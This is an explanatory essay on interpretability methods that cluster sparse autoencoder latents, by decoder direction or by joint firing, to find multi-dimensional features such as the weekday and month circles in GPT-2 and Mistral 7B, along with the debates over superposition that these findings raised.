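# Using sparse autoencoder latents to find the low-dimensional subspaces in which a language model computes

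## What a sparse autoencoder gives, and what a subspace search asks of it

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token position. Mechanistic interpretability researchers use these vectors and the model's weights to try to work out which algorithms the model runs. The individual numbers in an activation are usually hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned directions, in the hope that each direction has one meaning.

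Some of what a model represents does not seem to fit in one direction. The days of the week, for example, form a cycle, and laying them out in a circle takes two dimensions. Researchers therefore look for groups of SAE latents whose directions together span the few dimensions in which a model represents such a quantity and, ideally, computes with it. It is hard to tell whether a group found this way reflects the model's own structure or is an artifact of the method.

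### Activations, the residual stream and superposition

Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers communicate through a vector at each token position, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. A layer "reads" the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and "writes" to it by adding a vector. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while an attention head (a component that moves information between token positions) often works with only 64 or 128. Layers can therefore pass information to one another in different subspaces. A subspace is the set of all vectors made by adding multiples of a few directions. One direction gives a line through the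 origin, and two give a plane. What a layer writes into a subspace stays there unless a later layer removes it.

Nothing in this arithmetic makes the coordinate axes special. If we rotate the stream and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the model behaves exactly as before. However, Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that individual coordinates do have some special significance in trained models, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. But coordinates are still far from matching meanings one to one, so researchers have to search for the meaningful directions.

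The usual guide in that search is the linear representation hypothesis. In the version of Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, every feature, meaning something the model represents, has its own direction, and the activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, write this as

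$$x(t) = \sum_i v_i\, f_i(t),$$

where $x(t)$ is the activation for input $t$, $f_i(t)$ is a single number giving the strength of feature $i$ (zero when the feature is absent), and $v_i$ is the direction of that feature.

The sum may have many more terms than the activation has dimensions, which is called superposition. Only $d$ directions can be exactly at right angles in $d$ dimensions, but many more can be nearly so. Because the angles are not exact, an active feature makes several others appear slightly active too. This interference does little harm if features are sparse, that is, rarely active, because two features that seldom occur together seldom interfere with each other. Elhage and colleagues showed this in 2022 with a toy network that had to store five features in two dimensions. The network stored only the two most important features, at right angles, when all five were active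 most of the time, but stored more of them, with some interference, when they were sparse.

How far the hypothesis holds in real models is disputed. In *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith distinguishes a weak form, that many features are directions, from a strong form, that all or nearly all of them are. He considers the weak form well supported, but argues that finding more linear representations is little evidence for the strong form. He later wrote that he should have argued against the strong form more confidently.

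The hypothesis also contains two claims that can come apart. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, a co-author of *Toy Models of Superposition*, concedes that its definition ran them together: that features are one-dimensional, and that they behave linearly, so that features combine by addition and a feature grows stronger by scaling. Olah thinks the linearity matters more, and that most interpretability work could adapt to features of several dimensions with little change. Engels and colleagues propose such a version. They replace the direction $v_i$ by a matrix $V_i$ with a few columns, and the number $f_i(t)$ by a short vector:

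$$x(t) = \sum_i V_i\, f_i(t).$$

A subspace search still assumes that a model's activations are sums of features, but it allows a feature to have more than one dimension. Each feature occupies a small subspace that is nearly orthogonal to those of the other features. Each feature must also be irreducible, meaning that no rotation or shift splits it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together.

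### The autoencoder

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard form. An encoder turns the activation $x$, a vector of $d$ numbers, into a longer vector $z$ of $n$ numbers, and a decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the activation:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

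Each of the $n$ units is a latent. The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row per latent, and the product measures how well the activation matches that row. The vector $b_{\text{pre}}$ is a learned offset that the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A latent is active, or "fires", when its value is above zero, and $b_{\text{enc}}$ sets how strong the match must be for each latent to fire. The matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ has one column per latent. Column $i$ is the decoder direction $d_i$, which latent $i$ adds to the reconstruction, multiplied by the latent's value. If only latents 17 and 204 fire on some token, with values 3 and 1.5, the reconstruction is $b_{\text{pre}} + 3d_{17} + 1.5d_{204}$. The full set of decoder directions is the dictionary.

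Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make the following loss small over a large number of activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of the latents' values, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. Without this sparsity penalty, the autoencoder could activate many latents weakly on every token. The penalty also shrinks every positive value towards zero, including those needed for an accurate reconstruction. Gao and colleagues avoid this shrinkage with a different encoder, $z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}))$, which keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then the reconstruction error alone. They used this design to train an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's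 residual stream.

Both designs restrict latents to positive values, so a latent can add its decoder direction but cannot subtract it. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that an SAE therefore needs a pair of latents with opposite directions for each "bidirectional" feature, which runs both ways along a line. By the same reasoning, an SAE needs at least three latents to reach every point of a plane, even though two directions span it.

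Principal component analysis (PCA), an older method than the SAE, finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary next most, and so on. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that an ordinary autoencoder with a narrow middle layer does much the same thing as PCA, since both compress the data into fewer numbers. An SAE's middle layer can instead be wider than its input, but only a few of its latents are active at once. For activations of 512 numbers, Bricken and colleagues mostly analysed a dictionary of 4,096 latents, and they trained some dictionaries with as many as 131,072.

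Two effects make large dictionaries harder to interpret. In feature splitting, one feature spreads over several latents as the dictionary grows. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) gives the example of a "math" latent that splits into "algebra", "geometry" and others. In absorption, a general latent fails to fire where a more specific latent has taken over its content. Splitting is the reason to look for groups of latents, and absorption leaves those groups incomplete on some inputs.

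### From a group of latents to a cloud of points

Suppose a researcher has picked out a group $G$ of latents, by whatever rule. To see what the group represents, Engels and colleagues run the SAE on a large set of activations, set every latent outside the group to zero, and decode what is left:

$$\hat{x}_G(t) = \sum_{i \in G} z_i(t)\, d_i .$$

They skip the tokens on which no latent in the group fires. Each remaining token gives one vector, and all these vectors lie in the subspace spanned by the group's decoder directions. (Adding the offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ would shift all the vectors equally without changing the shape they form.) PCA then reduces the vectors to two or three dimensions for plotting. In the open language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, some of these plots show the days or months in order around a circle. The first principal component usually tracks how strongly the group fires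 as a whole, so the circle appears in the second and third, and the full shape is closer to a cone. We would expect this from Olah's account of linear features, in which scaling a point changes the intensity but not the meaning, so each meaning is a ray from the origin.

Another way to get a cloud from the same group is to project the model's original activations onto the subspace. This projected cloud can differ from the decoded one, which contains only what the encoder kept. It also includes anything else the model stores partly along those directions, since features in superposition overlap slightly. A shape that appears in both clouds is less likely to be an artifact of the encoder. Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle in Mistral 7B both ways.

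Neither procedure changes what the model does. To do that, researchers edit an activation and let the remaining layers run. Ablation removes part of the activation, or sets it to its average, to see what the model does worse without it. Bricken and colleagues subtracted the contribution of one latent that fires on Arabic script, and the model's predictions of Arabic text got worse. Patching replaces part of the activation with its value from another input, to see whether the output changes to match. If the prompt asks for the day two days after Monday, and the weekday part of the activation is replaced with the one from a prompt about Thursday, the answer should change from Wednesday to Saturday.

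### Three meanings of "basis"

In linear algebra, a basis of a $d$-dimensional space is a set of $d$ vectors that can be combined to give every vector in the space in exactly one way. An SAE dictionary with more latents than dimensions is overcomplete, so it cannot be a basis in this sense. Without the sparsity requirement, the same activation could be written in infinitely many ways. The literature still uses the phrase "feature basis", which can mean three different things.

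Finding the right directions for a model's activations can mean three things. The first is finding directions that span the activations, which is easy because almost any $d$ random directions span a $d$-dimensional space, and PCA gives an orthogonal set. The second is finding directions that code the activations sparsely, so that a few of them are enough for each token. A sparse autoencoder's training loss rewards this. The third is finding the model's own units, the variables that its layers write and later layers read. Interpretability researchers want these units, but no term in the loss directly rewards finding them.

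Suppose that a model stores the day of the week as a point on a circle in a plane, and that later layers use the point's angle. Two perpendicular directions span the plane, but seven latents, one pointing at each day, give a sparser code because only one has to fire at a time. Because SAE training rewards sparsity, even a perfectly trained SAE might well return the seven latents, although the model uses the plane as a single unit.

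Good sparse coding can fail to recover the model's units in other ways. Gao and colleagues give the extreme example of an infinitely wide autoencoder that uses one latent per activation. It could reconstruct everything perfectly by filling the space densely with latents, but it would reveal no structure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* points out that training the same SAE twice on the same model and data may yield different concepts.

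The known conditions for a sparse code to be unique are of little help here. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) sets out the main one. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a linear combination of the others. If the spark is greater than $2m$, no activation has two different exact codes that each use at most $m$ latents. But if a dictionary has three latents in one plane, which is the kind of structure a subspace search is meant to find, its spark is at most three, so the guarantee covers only codes with a single active latent. Gao and colleagues used 32 or 128 active latents in several comparisons. Real decoder directions will lie near a common plane rather than exactly in it, but the competing codes then give such similar reconstructions that ordinary reconstruction error can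 hide the difference.

SAE latents are nonetheless reasonable candidates for the model's units. An SAE's encoder is about as simple as one of the model's own layers, so a layer could plausibly pick out whatever the encoder can. Bricken and colleagues chose SAEs over more powerful dictionary learning methods partly because a powerful method might recover features that the model itself cannot extract. They remain agnostic about whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

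### Four inferences

A subspace search can live with some of this, because it does not need every latent to be right. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts that nobody specified in advance, and that the poor results come mainly from tasks where the concept is already known, such as detecting it in a text. Someone who already suspects a weekday circle can fit one to the activations directly. The SAE is there to propose subspaces that nobody thought to look for. To get from a proposal to the claim that the model computes in a given subspace, one has to make four inferences:

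1. *The dictionary contains what the model uses.* Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that latents learned from activations could in theory reflect patterns in the training text that play no part in the model's function. There is also the opposite risk, since every SAE leaves part of the activation unexplained, and no group of latents can recover a variable that sits in that part.

2. *The grouping puts together latents that belong together.* The researcher chooses a measure of likeness, such as the angle between decoder directions or how often two latents fire together, and usually a threshold as well. A loose threshold merges unrelated features, and a strict one cuts a single feature into pieces.

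3. *The structure in their span was not made by the SAE or the clustering.* A handful of unrelated detectors that never fire together will also produce a cloud with distinct arms, and a rule that selects latents with similar directions will return neighbours whether or not the model treats them as one variable.

4. *Later layers read that subspace.* Information stays in the residual stream whether or not anything uses it, so a clear shape in the activations is compatible with no effect on the output.

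The model's weights record how strongly each layer responds to each direction, but a large weight is weak evidence that a layer uses a subspace. Anthropic's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* shows why. Even with a perfect set of features, the connections between them would have to pass through the same crowded residual stream, and some would be large by accident. In the study's one-layer transformer, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to the output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on the output raised the model's loss by only 0.01 nats. Ablation and patching give stronger evidence that a layer uses a subspace.

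The inferences can also fail separately. A patching experiment may confirm that later layers read a plane even if the latents that led to it are arbitrary slices of that plane, and a clustering method can group latents badly even if the dictionary matches the model well.

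## The case for grouping latents by direction

Engels and colleagues argue that some features cannot be broken down into one-dimensional ones, and that an SAE represents each such feature with many latents whose decoder directions are similar. If they are right, clustering those directions should recover the features' subspaces, even if we don't know in advance what the features mean.

### What counts as irreducible

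A useful definition of a two-dimensional feature has to exclude pairs of unrelated numbers. Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function that assigns a vector of $d_f$ numbers to some inputs, and the feature is active on those inputs. Over a large body of text, these vectors have some probability distribution. The feature is reducible if we can rotate and shift the vectors, then split their coordinates into two parts, $a$ and $b$, so that the resulting distribution is separable or a mixture.

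It is separable if $a$ and $b$ are statistically independent:

$$p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b).$$

The paper's example is the latitude and longitude of places. The two often occur together, but under the definition they are two features if knowing one gives no information about the other. Every normal distribution is separable, because it can be rotated so that its axes line up with the coordinates.

It is a mixture if the cloud consists of two parts that do not overlap, one of which has fewer dimensions:

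$$p(a,b) = w\,q(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,r(a,b), \qquad 0 < w < 1.$$

Here $\delta(b)$ puts all its probability at $b = 0$, so only $a$ varies on a share $w$ of the inputs. A different distribution $r$ applies to the rest. An example is a dog's breed, coded with one coordinate per breed that is 1 for the right breed and 0 for the others. The code has many dimensions, but at most one is nonzero for any input, so it is a list of one-dimensional features.

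An irreducible feature is neither separable nor a mixture. Its points spread through the whole subspace, and its coordinates depend on each other however we rotate them. In a circle, the simplest case, a point's horizontal position narrows its vertical position to two values, and this is true under any rotation.

Both conditions concern the distribution of the data, so they may not reflect how a model uses a feature. For example, a model that estimates the distance between two cities needs latitude and longitude together, even if the two are independent in the training text. Taken literally, the formula for a mixture also covers any seven separate weekday points, because we can always rotate and shift them until two lie on the line $b = 0$, and those two then form the lower-dimensional part. A weekday circle therefore meets the strict definition only if the model also uses the positions between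 the days. Engels and colleagues looked for such positions in Mistral 7B with phrases like "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". At layer 30, the early version of each day lies closer to the previous day on the circle, and the late version lies closer to the next.

### Two scores for real data

Real clouds are noisy and almost never meet either condition exactly, so the paper replaces each with a score. The separability index is

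$$S(f) = \min I(a;b),$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, the number of bits that knowing $a$ provides about $b$, and the minimum is over all rotations. A normal distribution scores zero. For a two-dimensional cloud, the researchers try 1,000 angles. At each angle, they sort the points into a grid of 40 by 40 cells and compute the mutual information from the counts.

The $\epsilon$-mixture index is the largest share of points that fits into one thin band:

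$$M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\!\left(|v \cdot f(t) + c| < \epsilon \sqrt{E[(v \cdot f(t) + c)^2]}\right).$$

The vector $v$ sets the band's orientation and $c$ its position. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the value used in the paper, a point is inside the band if $|v \cdot f + c|$ is less than a tenth of its root-mean-square value. For ten equally common dog breeds, the coordinate for "poodle" is zero on nine inputs out of ten, so the index is 0.9. A low score on this index and a high score on separability both suggest that a feature is irreducible.

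In the published version of the paper, Engels and colleagues report a separability index of 0.95 bits and a mixture index of 0.475 for the days of the week, both better than those of a typical cluster. However, 0.475 is high for a circle. By the formula above, points spread evenly around a circle would score about 0.22, and seven equally common points at the corners of a regular heptagon would score 2/7, or about 0.29. Almost half of the weekday points fit into one narrow band, so they are less evenly spread than the word "circle" suggests. The score would rise if some days occurred more often than others, or if the latents fired only weakly on some tokens.

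### Superposition with subspaces

Engels and colleagues use this definition of irreducibility to state their version of superposition, the multi-dimensional superposition hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, an activation is a sum $\sum_i V_i f_i(t)$ of many more features than the activation has dimensions. Each $f_i$ is sparse, low-dimensional and irreducible, and the subspaces of any two features are $\delta$-orthogonal, meaning that the dot product of a unit vector from one and a unit vector from the other has absolute value at most $\delta$.

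The original hypothesis can describe the same activations as the new one, because any feature in a plane can be rewritten as two one-dimensional features, one per axis. A good fit to the activations is therefore not enough to choose between the hypotheses. But the two one-dimensional features would depend on each other, and the original hypothesis does not specify how much features may depend on each other. The new hypothesis is stricter because it treats each irreducible feature as one unit and requires separate units to be independent.

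Features with more dimensions take up more room. The paper proves that $d$ dimensions can hold at least

$$\frac{1}{d_{\max}}\, e^{\,C (d/d_{\max}^2)\,\delta^2}$$

pairwise $\delta$-orthogonal subspaces of up to $d_{\max}$ dimensions each, for some constant $C$. The number still grows exponentially with $d$, but going from lines to planes divides the exponent by four. The paper's upper bound is much higher, so the true cost could be smaller. If the lower bound is close to the truth, training should strongly favour packing each feature into as few dimensions as possible.

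### Why one feature should produce many similar latents

Suppose an SAE has only two latents for a feature that lies in a plane. Both have to be active on nearly every input where the feature is active, because if one alone were often sufficient to reconstruct the feature, the feature would be a mixture. The sparsity penalty discourages having both active so often. An SAE with more latents can spread them around the plane and activate only those closest to the current point. Engels and colleagues conclude that a large enough SAE will probably learn many latents for the feature, and that these latents will have similar directions.

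They checked this on artificial data. An SAE with two latents, trained on points from a single circle, used both latents on every point and shifted its offset so that positive activations could cover the whole circle. An SAE with ten latents spread them around the circle and activated only some of them on each point. The paper notes that there is no natural choice of latent directions in the second case. Any even spread around the circle would work about as well, so the individual latents depend partly on chance in training, while the plane containing the circle is a property of the data.

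Suppose the seven days of the week are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0° and Tuesday at 51.4°. If the SAE has one latent pointing at each day, then each day needs only its own latent, with value 1, and the L1 penalty is 1. Now suppose the SAE instead has four latents along the axes, at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. It needs four because latents cannot be negative. Tuesday's coordinates are 0.62 and 0.78, so it needs two latents and its penalty is about 1.41. The average penalty over the week is about 1.27. Both dictionaries reconstruct every day perfectly, but the one with seven latents has the lower penalty.

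Clustering then depends on the cosine of the angle between decoder directions (their cosine similarity), which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.

| Distance between days | Angle | Cosine in the plane | Cosine with a shared component |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 51.4° | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Two days | 102.9° | −0.22 | 0.39 |
| Three days | 154.3° | −0.90 | 0.05 |

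A threshold of 0.6 links each day only to its two neighbours. The Monday and Thursday latents point in nearly opposite directions, but Tuesday and Wednesday connect them, so all seven latents end up in one cluster. The method needs this chaining because no threshold above zero would link Monday to Thursday directly. Chaining is also fragile, since raising the threshold to 0.65 breaks the cluster into seven single latents. Missing latents can break it too. If the SAE has no latent for Tuesday, the other six still form a chain, but if it also lacks one for Friday, the chain splits in two.

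The last column of the table is closer to the real clusters. The cone shape of the clouds suggests that the latents of a real weekday group share a component that tracks how strongly the group fires. If this component makes up half of each direction's squared length, every cosine rises, and neighbouring latents stay linked at any threshold up to 0.81. The latents then span three dimensions instead of two.

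The dictionary with four latents shows how the method can miss a feature. Its latents span the same plane as the seven latents do, but neighbours have a cosine of 0 and opposites a cosine of −1, so any positive threshold leaves the four latents separate. The sparsity penalty discourages this arrangement, but a small SAE might still learn it because it frees three latents for other features, which is why the argument requires a large SAE. The example also weakens the paper's claim that the spans of different clusters are approximately orthogonal by construction, because two opposite latents end up in different clusters even though they span the same line.

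### The algorithm and the circles

The search that Engels and colleagues ran has four steps:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between the decoder directions of the latents.
2. Cluster the latents. In the simplest version, draw a link between any two latents whose similarity is above a threshold, and take each connected component (a set of latents that one can reach from each other by following links) as a cluster.
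3. For each cluster, reconstruct the activations from its latents alone.
4. Project the reconstructions onto their main principal components, and look at the plots or compute the two indices.

The method worked almost perfectly on artificial data with a known answer. The researchers placed two circles in separate planes of a ten-dimensional space and trained an SAE with 64 latents. Nearly every latent that fired lay in one plane or the other, and clustering recovered both groups. But the test was easy because the circles were exactly orthogonal, only one was active at a time, and the researchers told the algorithm to look for two clusters.

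The experiment on GPT-2 small used an existing SAE with about 25,000 latents, trained on the residual stream at layer 7. It grouped the latents by spectral clustering instead of a threshold. Spectral clustering uses all the similarities at once and divides the latents into a preset number of clusters, here 1,000. A manual search of about 500 clusters found three circles: the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century, each in order.

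Mistral 7B needed a different procedure, because spectral clustering was hard to run on the 65,536 latents of its SAE. The researchers linked each latent to its two nearest neighbours, removed links with a cosine below 0.5, and took the connected components. At layer 8 this gave about 2,700 clusters of between 2 and 1,000 latents. They inspected roughly 2,000 of these and again found circles for the days of the week and the months, but not for the years. Unlike GPT-2's circles, these also included "weekend", between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter", between December and January. The number of neighbours hardly affected whether the weekday cluster appeared. The cosine threshold mattered more. If it was too low, all the latents merged into one cluster, and if it was too high, each stood alone, but the weekday cluster appeared over a fairly wide range in between.

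The researchers found the circles by eye, then tested whether the two indices would also have found them. For each GPT-2 cluster, they averaged both indices over several pairs of neighbouring principal components, then ranked all 1,000 clusters by the product of $S$ and $1 - M_\epsilon$. The days came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. This is good evidence that the indices track something people also see in the plots, although the result depends on how one combines them. When the researchers ranked the clusters on each index separately and scored each cluster by the better of its two ranks, the days came 8th and the years 12th, but the months fell to 105th, so someone who read only the top 50 would have missed them.

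### Why so few?

Engels and colleagues found five clear circles among thousands of clusters from two models, and all five were about the calendar. They say they do not know why they found so few interpretable cases. They may have failed to understand some of the high-scoring clusters. Most multi-dimensional features may have more than two dimensions, in which case two-dimensional plots and scores could easily miss them. The clustering may also be too weak, or there may not be many multi-dimensional features.

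The high-scoring clusters are compatible with the first of these explanations. The top clusters in GPT-2 include one for the word "such" and one for the letter "B". In both, the points also seem to group by the next token, independently of the current one. This could mean that the clusters represent the model's predictions about the text, as earlier work found in small transformers trained on artificial data, but the paper treats this only as a hint.

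Their other doubt is that the definitions are purely statistical. An appendix gives an alternative based on what the model does. A subspace qualifies if swapping its contents between any two prompts always swaps the model's answers too, and the representation is multi-dimensional if no one-dimensional subspace qualifies. This definition is much closer to what a subspace search is meant to find. But one can apply it only to a chosen set of prompts, so it can't be used to find features nobody has thought of. The paper therefore uses the statistical definition for the search and tests the weekday and month circles separately, by intervening on them.

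### Non-linear, or only multi-dimensional?

The paper first circulated as *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, and the title started an argument about what "linear" means. Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, distinguishes linearity from one-dimensionality, so a weekday circle can be linear by his definition. Engels and colleagues accept the point in a footnote to the final version. They call their features linear in that each lies in a low-dimensional subspace, and non-linear only in that the subspace has more than one dimension.

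Olah's account raises a problem for anyone who interprets latents one at a time. If each meaning is a ray, a circular feature is in effect a continuous collection of rays. An SAE picks out a few of them, and nothing about the circle makes those few special. Olah also considers that the circle may be only a set of one-dimensional features that occur together, and suggests continuity as a test. If a model places midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, that favours a single multi-dimensional feature. The positions of "very early" and "very late" in Mistral 7B are evidence of this kind, though they come from one model and artificial phrases. Even if the feature is multi-dimensional, Olah adds, some directions might be a particularly natural set for describing it.

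In Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024), Jake Mendel argues that the same circles pose a bigger problem for the superposition hypothesis. He proposes testing whether we understand an activation space by describing it to someone else, in terms we both understand, and seeing whether they can build one that works equally well. Under superposition, our description would list the features and say when each is active, and their directions wouldn't matter as long as they were nearly orthogonal. A copy of GPT-2 built from that description would represent all seven days of the week, but in no particular order. Mendel argues that the order is a more interesting finding than the days lying close together or sharing a subspace.

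The multi-dimensional hypothesis partly answers this objection by treating the circle as a single feature, so the order of the days is part of that feature's description. But it doesn't explain why one feature should lie near another. Mendel points to two-dimensional maps of SAE dictionaries, in which latents with related meanings lie close together. Near-orthogonality explains small, arbitrary overlaps, but it doesn't predict this grouping by meaning.

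Mendel suspects that such structure is everywhere and that researchers found the circles first because they were the easiest to see. A circle fits on a flat plot, and earlier work on small networks trained to do modular addition had led researchers to expect one. In the comments under *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a co-author of the circle paper replied that most clusters did not look interesting, and that striking geometry did not seem to be ubiquitous in the models they had studied. But the 500 GPT-2 clusters they plotted were those with the highest average similarity between latents, so looser groups, including any with few latents spread widely around a plane, were less likely to be included. Another commenter disputed that circles were a sign of biased searching, arguing that a circle is essentially the only non-trivial way to represent modular addition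 and should therefore turn up often.

A further objection is that superposition can accommodate any circle if it allows us to specify the similarity between every pair of directions, because those similarities fix the arrangement up to a rotation. That is true, but it makes the superposition hypothesis nearly empty, because a table of every pairwise similarity is just the geometry in another form. Mendel leaves open whether the structure will need a separate explanation for each case, an addition to superposition, or a new theory that replaces it. If a new theory replaces it, SAE latents could resemble clusters of similar sentences in a space organised by meaning. The clusters would be real, but they would result from how the space is organised and would not be its basic units.

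### What else has similar directions

The argument from sparsity implies that the latents of a multi-dimensional feature will have similar directions. The search relies on something closer to the converse, that latents with similar directions usually belong to one feature. Other clusterings of decoder directions suggest that they often don't.

*HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters of the SAE Decoder* applies an algorithm that groups latents only where they are densely packed and labels the rest as noise. In the SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, it labelled more than 90% of the latents at every layer as noise. In the best layer of GPT-2 small, it placed about 35% in clusters. One cluster, at layer 5, holds eight latents for days of the week and for "Yesterday", and a plot of their directions shows the same circular pattern that Engels and colleagues had found at a different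 layer using spectral clustering. The weekday group is therefore less likely to be an artifact of spectral clustering.

But most of the other clusters the post describes are not obviously multi-dimensional features. One has 17 latents for compass directions, including four for "north" and five for "west", which looks more like feature splitting than a plane with north opposite south. Another contains latents for different senses of the word "side". A third has latents for olive oil, baking times and sesame seeds, which share a topic but hardly form a single variable. The latents within each group have similar directions, so only a further test, like the two indices, could distinguish these groups from the weekday cluster.

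A commenter on *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* plotted the decoder directions of the weekday latents at layer 7 of GPT-2. The days appeared in the right order, but much less clearly than in the reconstructed activations. Many of the latents fired on several days, with different strengths. Part of the circle therefore comes from how the latents combine on each token, which a method that compares only directions ignores.

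Cosine similarity also reflects things other than meaning. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for parallelograms among the decoder directions of Gemma 2 2B, where the step from one country to its capital would match the step for another. Their first search found mostly noise. In the model's early activations, they traced part of the problem to a direction for word length. "Switzerland" was out of place largely because it is a long word. The parallelograms became much clearer when they projected out such directions. But the projection relied on word pairs whose relation they already knew, so it is of little use for finding unknown features.

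At a larger scale, Li and colleagues found that latents for code and mathematics occupy a separate region from those for ordinary English. The directions as a whole also vary much more along some dimensions than others, and this imbalance is greatest in the middle layers. A cosine of 0.5 is more likely to arise by chance where directions are crowded, so a method with a single threshold could merge unrelated latents there and break up a real feature elsewhere.

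## The case for grouping latents by joint firing

A latent's decoder direction shows what the latent adds to an activation, but not when. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that two latents whose decoder directions have high cosine similarity may not be active on the same tokens. Some researchers therefore ignore the directions and group latents by their firing patterns, putting latents together if the activity of one depends on the activity of the others.

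The two kinds of likeness can come apart completely. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, measure joint firing by

$$\rho(i,j) = \frac{E[z_i z_j]}{\sqrt{E[z_i^2]\,E[z_j^2]}},$$

which is 0 if two latents never fire together and 1 if their values always stay in proportion. They prove that an SAE can reconstruct its activations perfectly while two of its latents have a cosine of 1 and a joint firing of 0, or a cosine of 0 and a joint firing of 1. If an SAE had one latent for Mondays in emails and another for Mondays in novels, for example, the two could share a direction and never fire on the same token.

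### Latents that fire on the same token

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for jointly firing groups in 2024, using existing SAEs for GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. They recorded which latents were active on each token, and in GPT-2 they counted a latent only if its value was above 1.5, to reduce noise. They scored each pair by Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both latents fire divided by the number on which at least one does. The division matters because a few latents fire on very many tokens. If one latent fires on 1,000 tokens and another fires on those same tokens and 99,000 others, they fire together 1,000 times but score only 0.01. Two latents that fire on 1,000 tokens each and share 500 score 0.33.

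The researchers linked latents by these scores and removed the weaker links until no connected group had more than 200 latents. To see what a group represents, they ran PCA on the values of its latents and plotted the result. Unlike Engels and colleagues, they did not use the decoder directions for either the grouping or the plot.

One group of five latents, at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, fires inside the random-looking strings at the end of social media links, such as "twitter.com/e2zNEIdX". One of the five fires mostly on lower-case letters. The others fire on different stretches of the string, and PCA separates the characters by their distance from the start of the string. The strings are about ten characters long, more than there are latents in the group, so a character's position seems to be represented by a combination of latents. The researchers have not yet tested how accurately one can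 read the position from that combination.

In a group from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, how strongly the latents fire matters too. The group fires on the word "of" in phrases about amounts. One latent is active in every case, and others fire on "some of" and "all of". When these two fire together, the phrase tends to describe an amount in between. It is more likely to be "many of" if the "some of" latent is stronger, and "almost all of" if the "all of" latent is stronger.

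Joint firing does not always indicate a shared quantity like this. GPT-2 has a group of latents for the uses of "how", with different latents for questions ("how did you guys meet?") and for degree ("how difficult this issue is"). Several of them fire together when the use is unclear, as in "how I train you". Clarke and colleagues suggest that this reflects uncertainty between readings, but separate detectors would also fire together on ambiguous text.

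The method also found the days of the week, at layer 0 of GPT-2. Seven of the group's eight latents each fire on one day. Within the group, the eighth marks day names that have no space before them, though it looks like a second latent for Tuesday when examined alone. It also links the other seven, which should rarely fire with one another, since a token names only one day, but each sometimes fires with the eighth. Months have a similar group, but it lacks the latent for May, which has no links. These groups depend on the same kind of fragile chaining as cosine clustering, with a shared latent in place of similar neighbours.

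PCA places the days in order around a ring, which is surprising because it gives each latent its own axis. If each day latent fired only on its own day, and all of them fired equally often and equally strongly, every pair of days would be the same distance apart and no order would stand out. The order must come from something else, perhaps weak firing on neighbouring days.

### How independent are the rest?

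Clarke and colleagues compared how often each pair of latents fires together with the rate expected if the two were independent, which is the product of their firing rates. Many pairs fire together less often than expected, and some more often. Clarke and colleagues conclude that most latents are independent and only a small fraction form groups. Across GPT-2 SAEs with 768 to 49,152 latents, joint firing became rarer and the groups became smaller as the SAE grew.

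The researchers suggest this may be because a small SAE has room only for a "red" latent and a "circle" latent, which fire together on red circles, while a larger one has room for a "red circle" latent. Some groups may therefore result from a shortage of latents and be weak evidence of how the model stores the information. Sparsity has a similar effect. In an SAE for the same layer of Gemma with about 22 active latents per token, compared with 80 in the standard one, the group for amounts has more distinct categories and fewer mixtures.

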